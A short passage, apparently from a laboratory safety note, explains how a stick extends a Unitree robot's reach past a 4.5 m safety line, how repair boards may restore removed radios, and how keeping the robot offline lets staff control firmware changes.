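If the robot holds a 1 m stick, its reach grows from 0.5 m to 1.5 m, which is more than its height. The tip can then touch the 4.5 m line without the robot falling over, so the line has to move outwards. Repairs can also change what the robot can do, because a replacement board may bring back a radio that the laboratory had removed.

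If the robot were online, firmware would be the hardest change to control, because Unitree could alter it overnight. The robot has no radios and is attached only to an offline laptop, so it gets new firmware only when someone in the laboratory installs it. That person can book the gantry for the tests on the same day.
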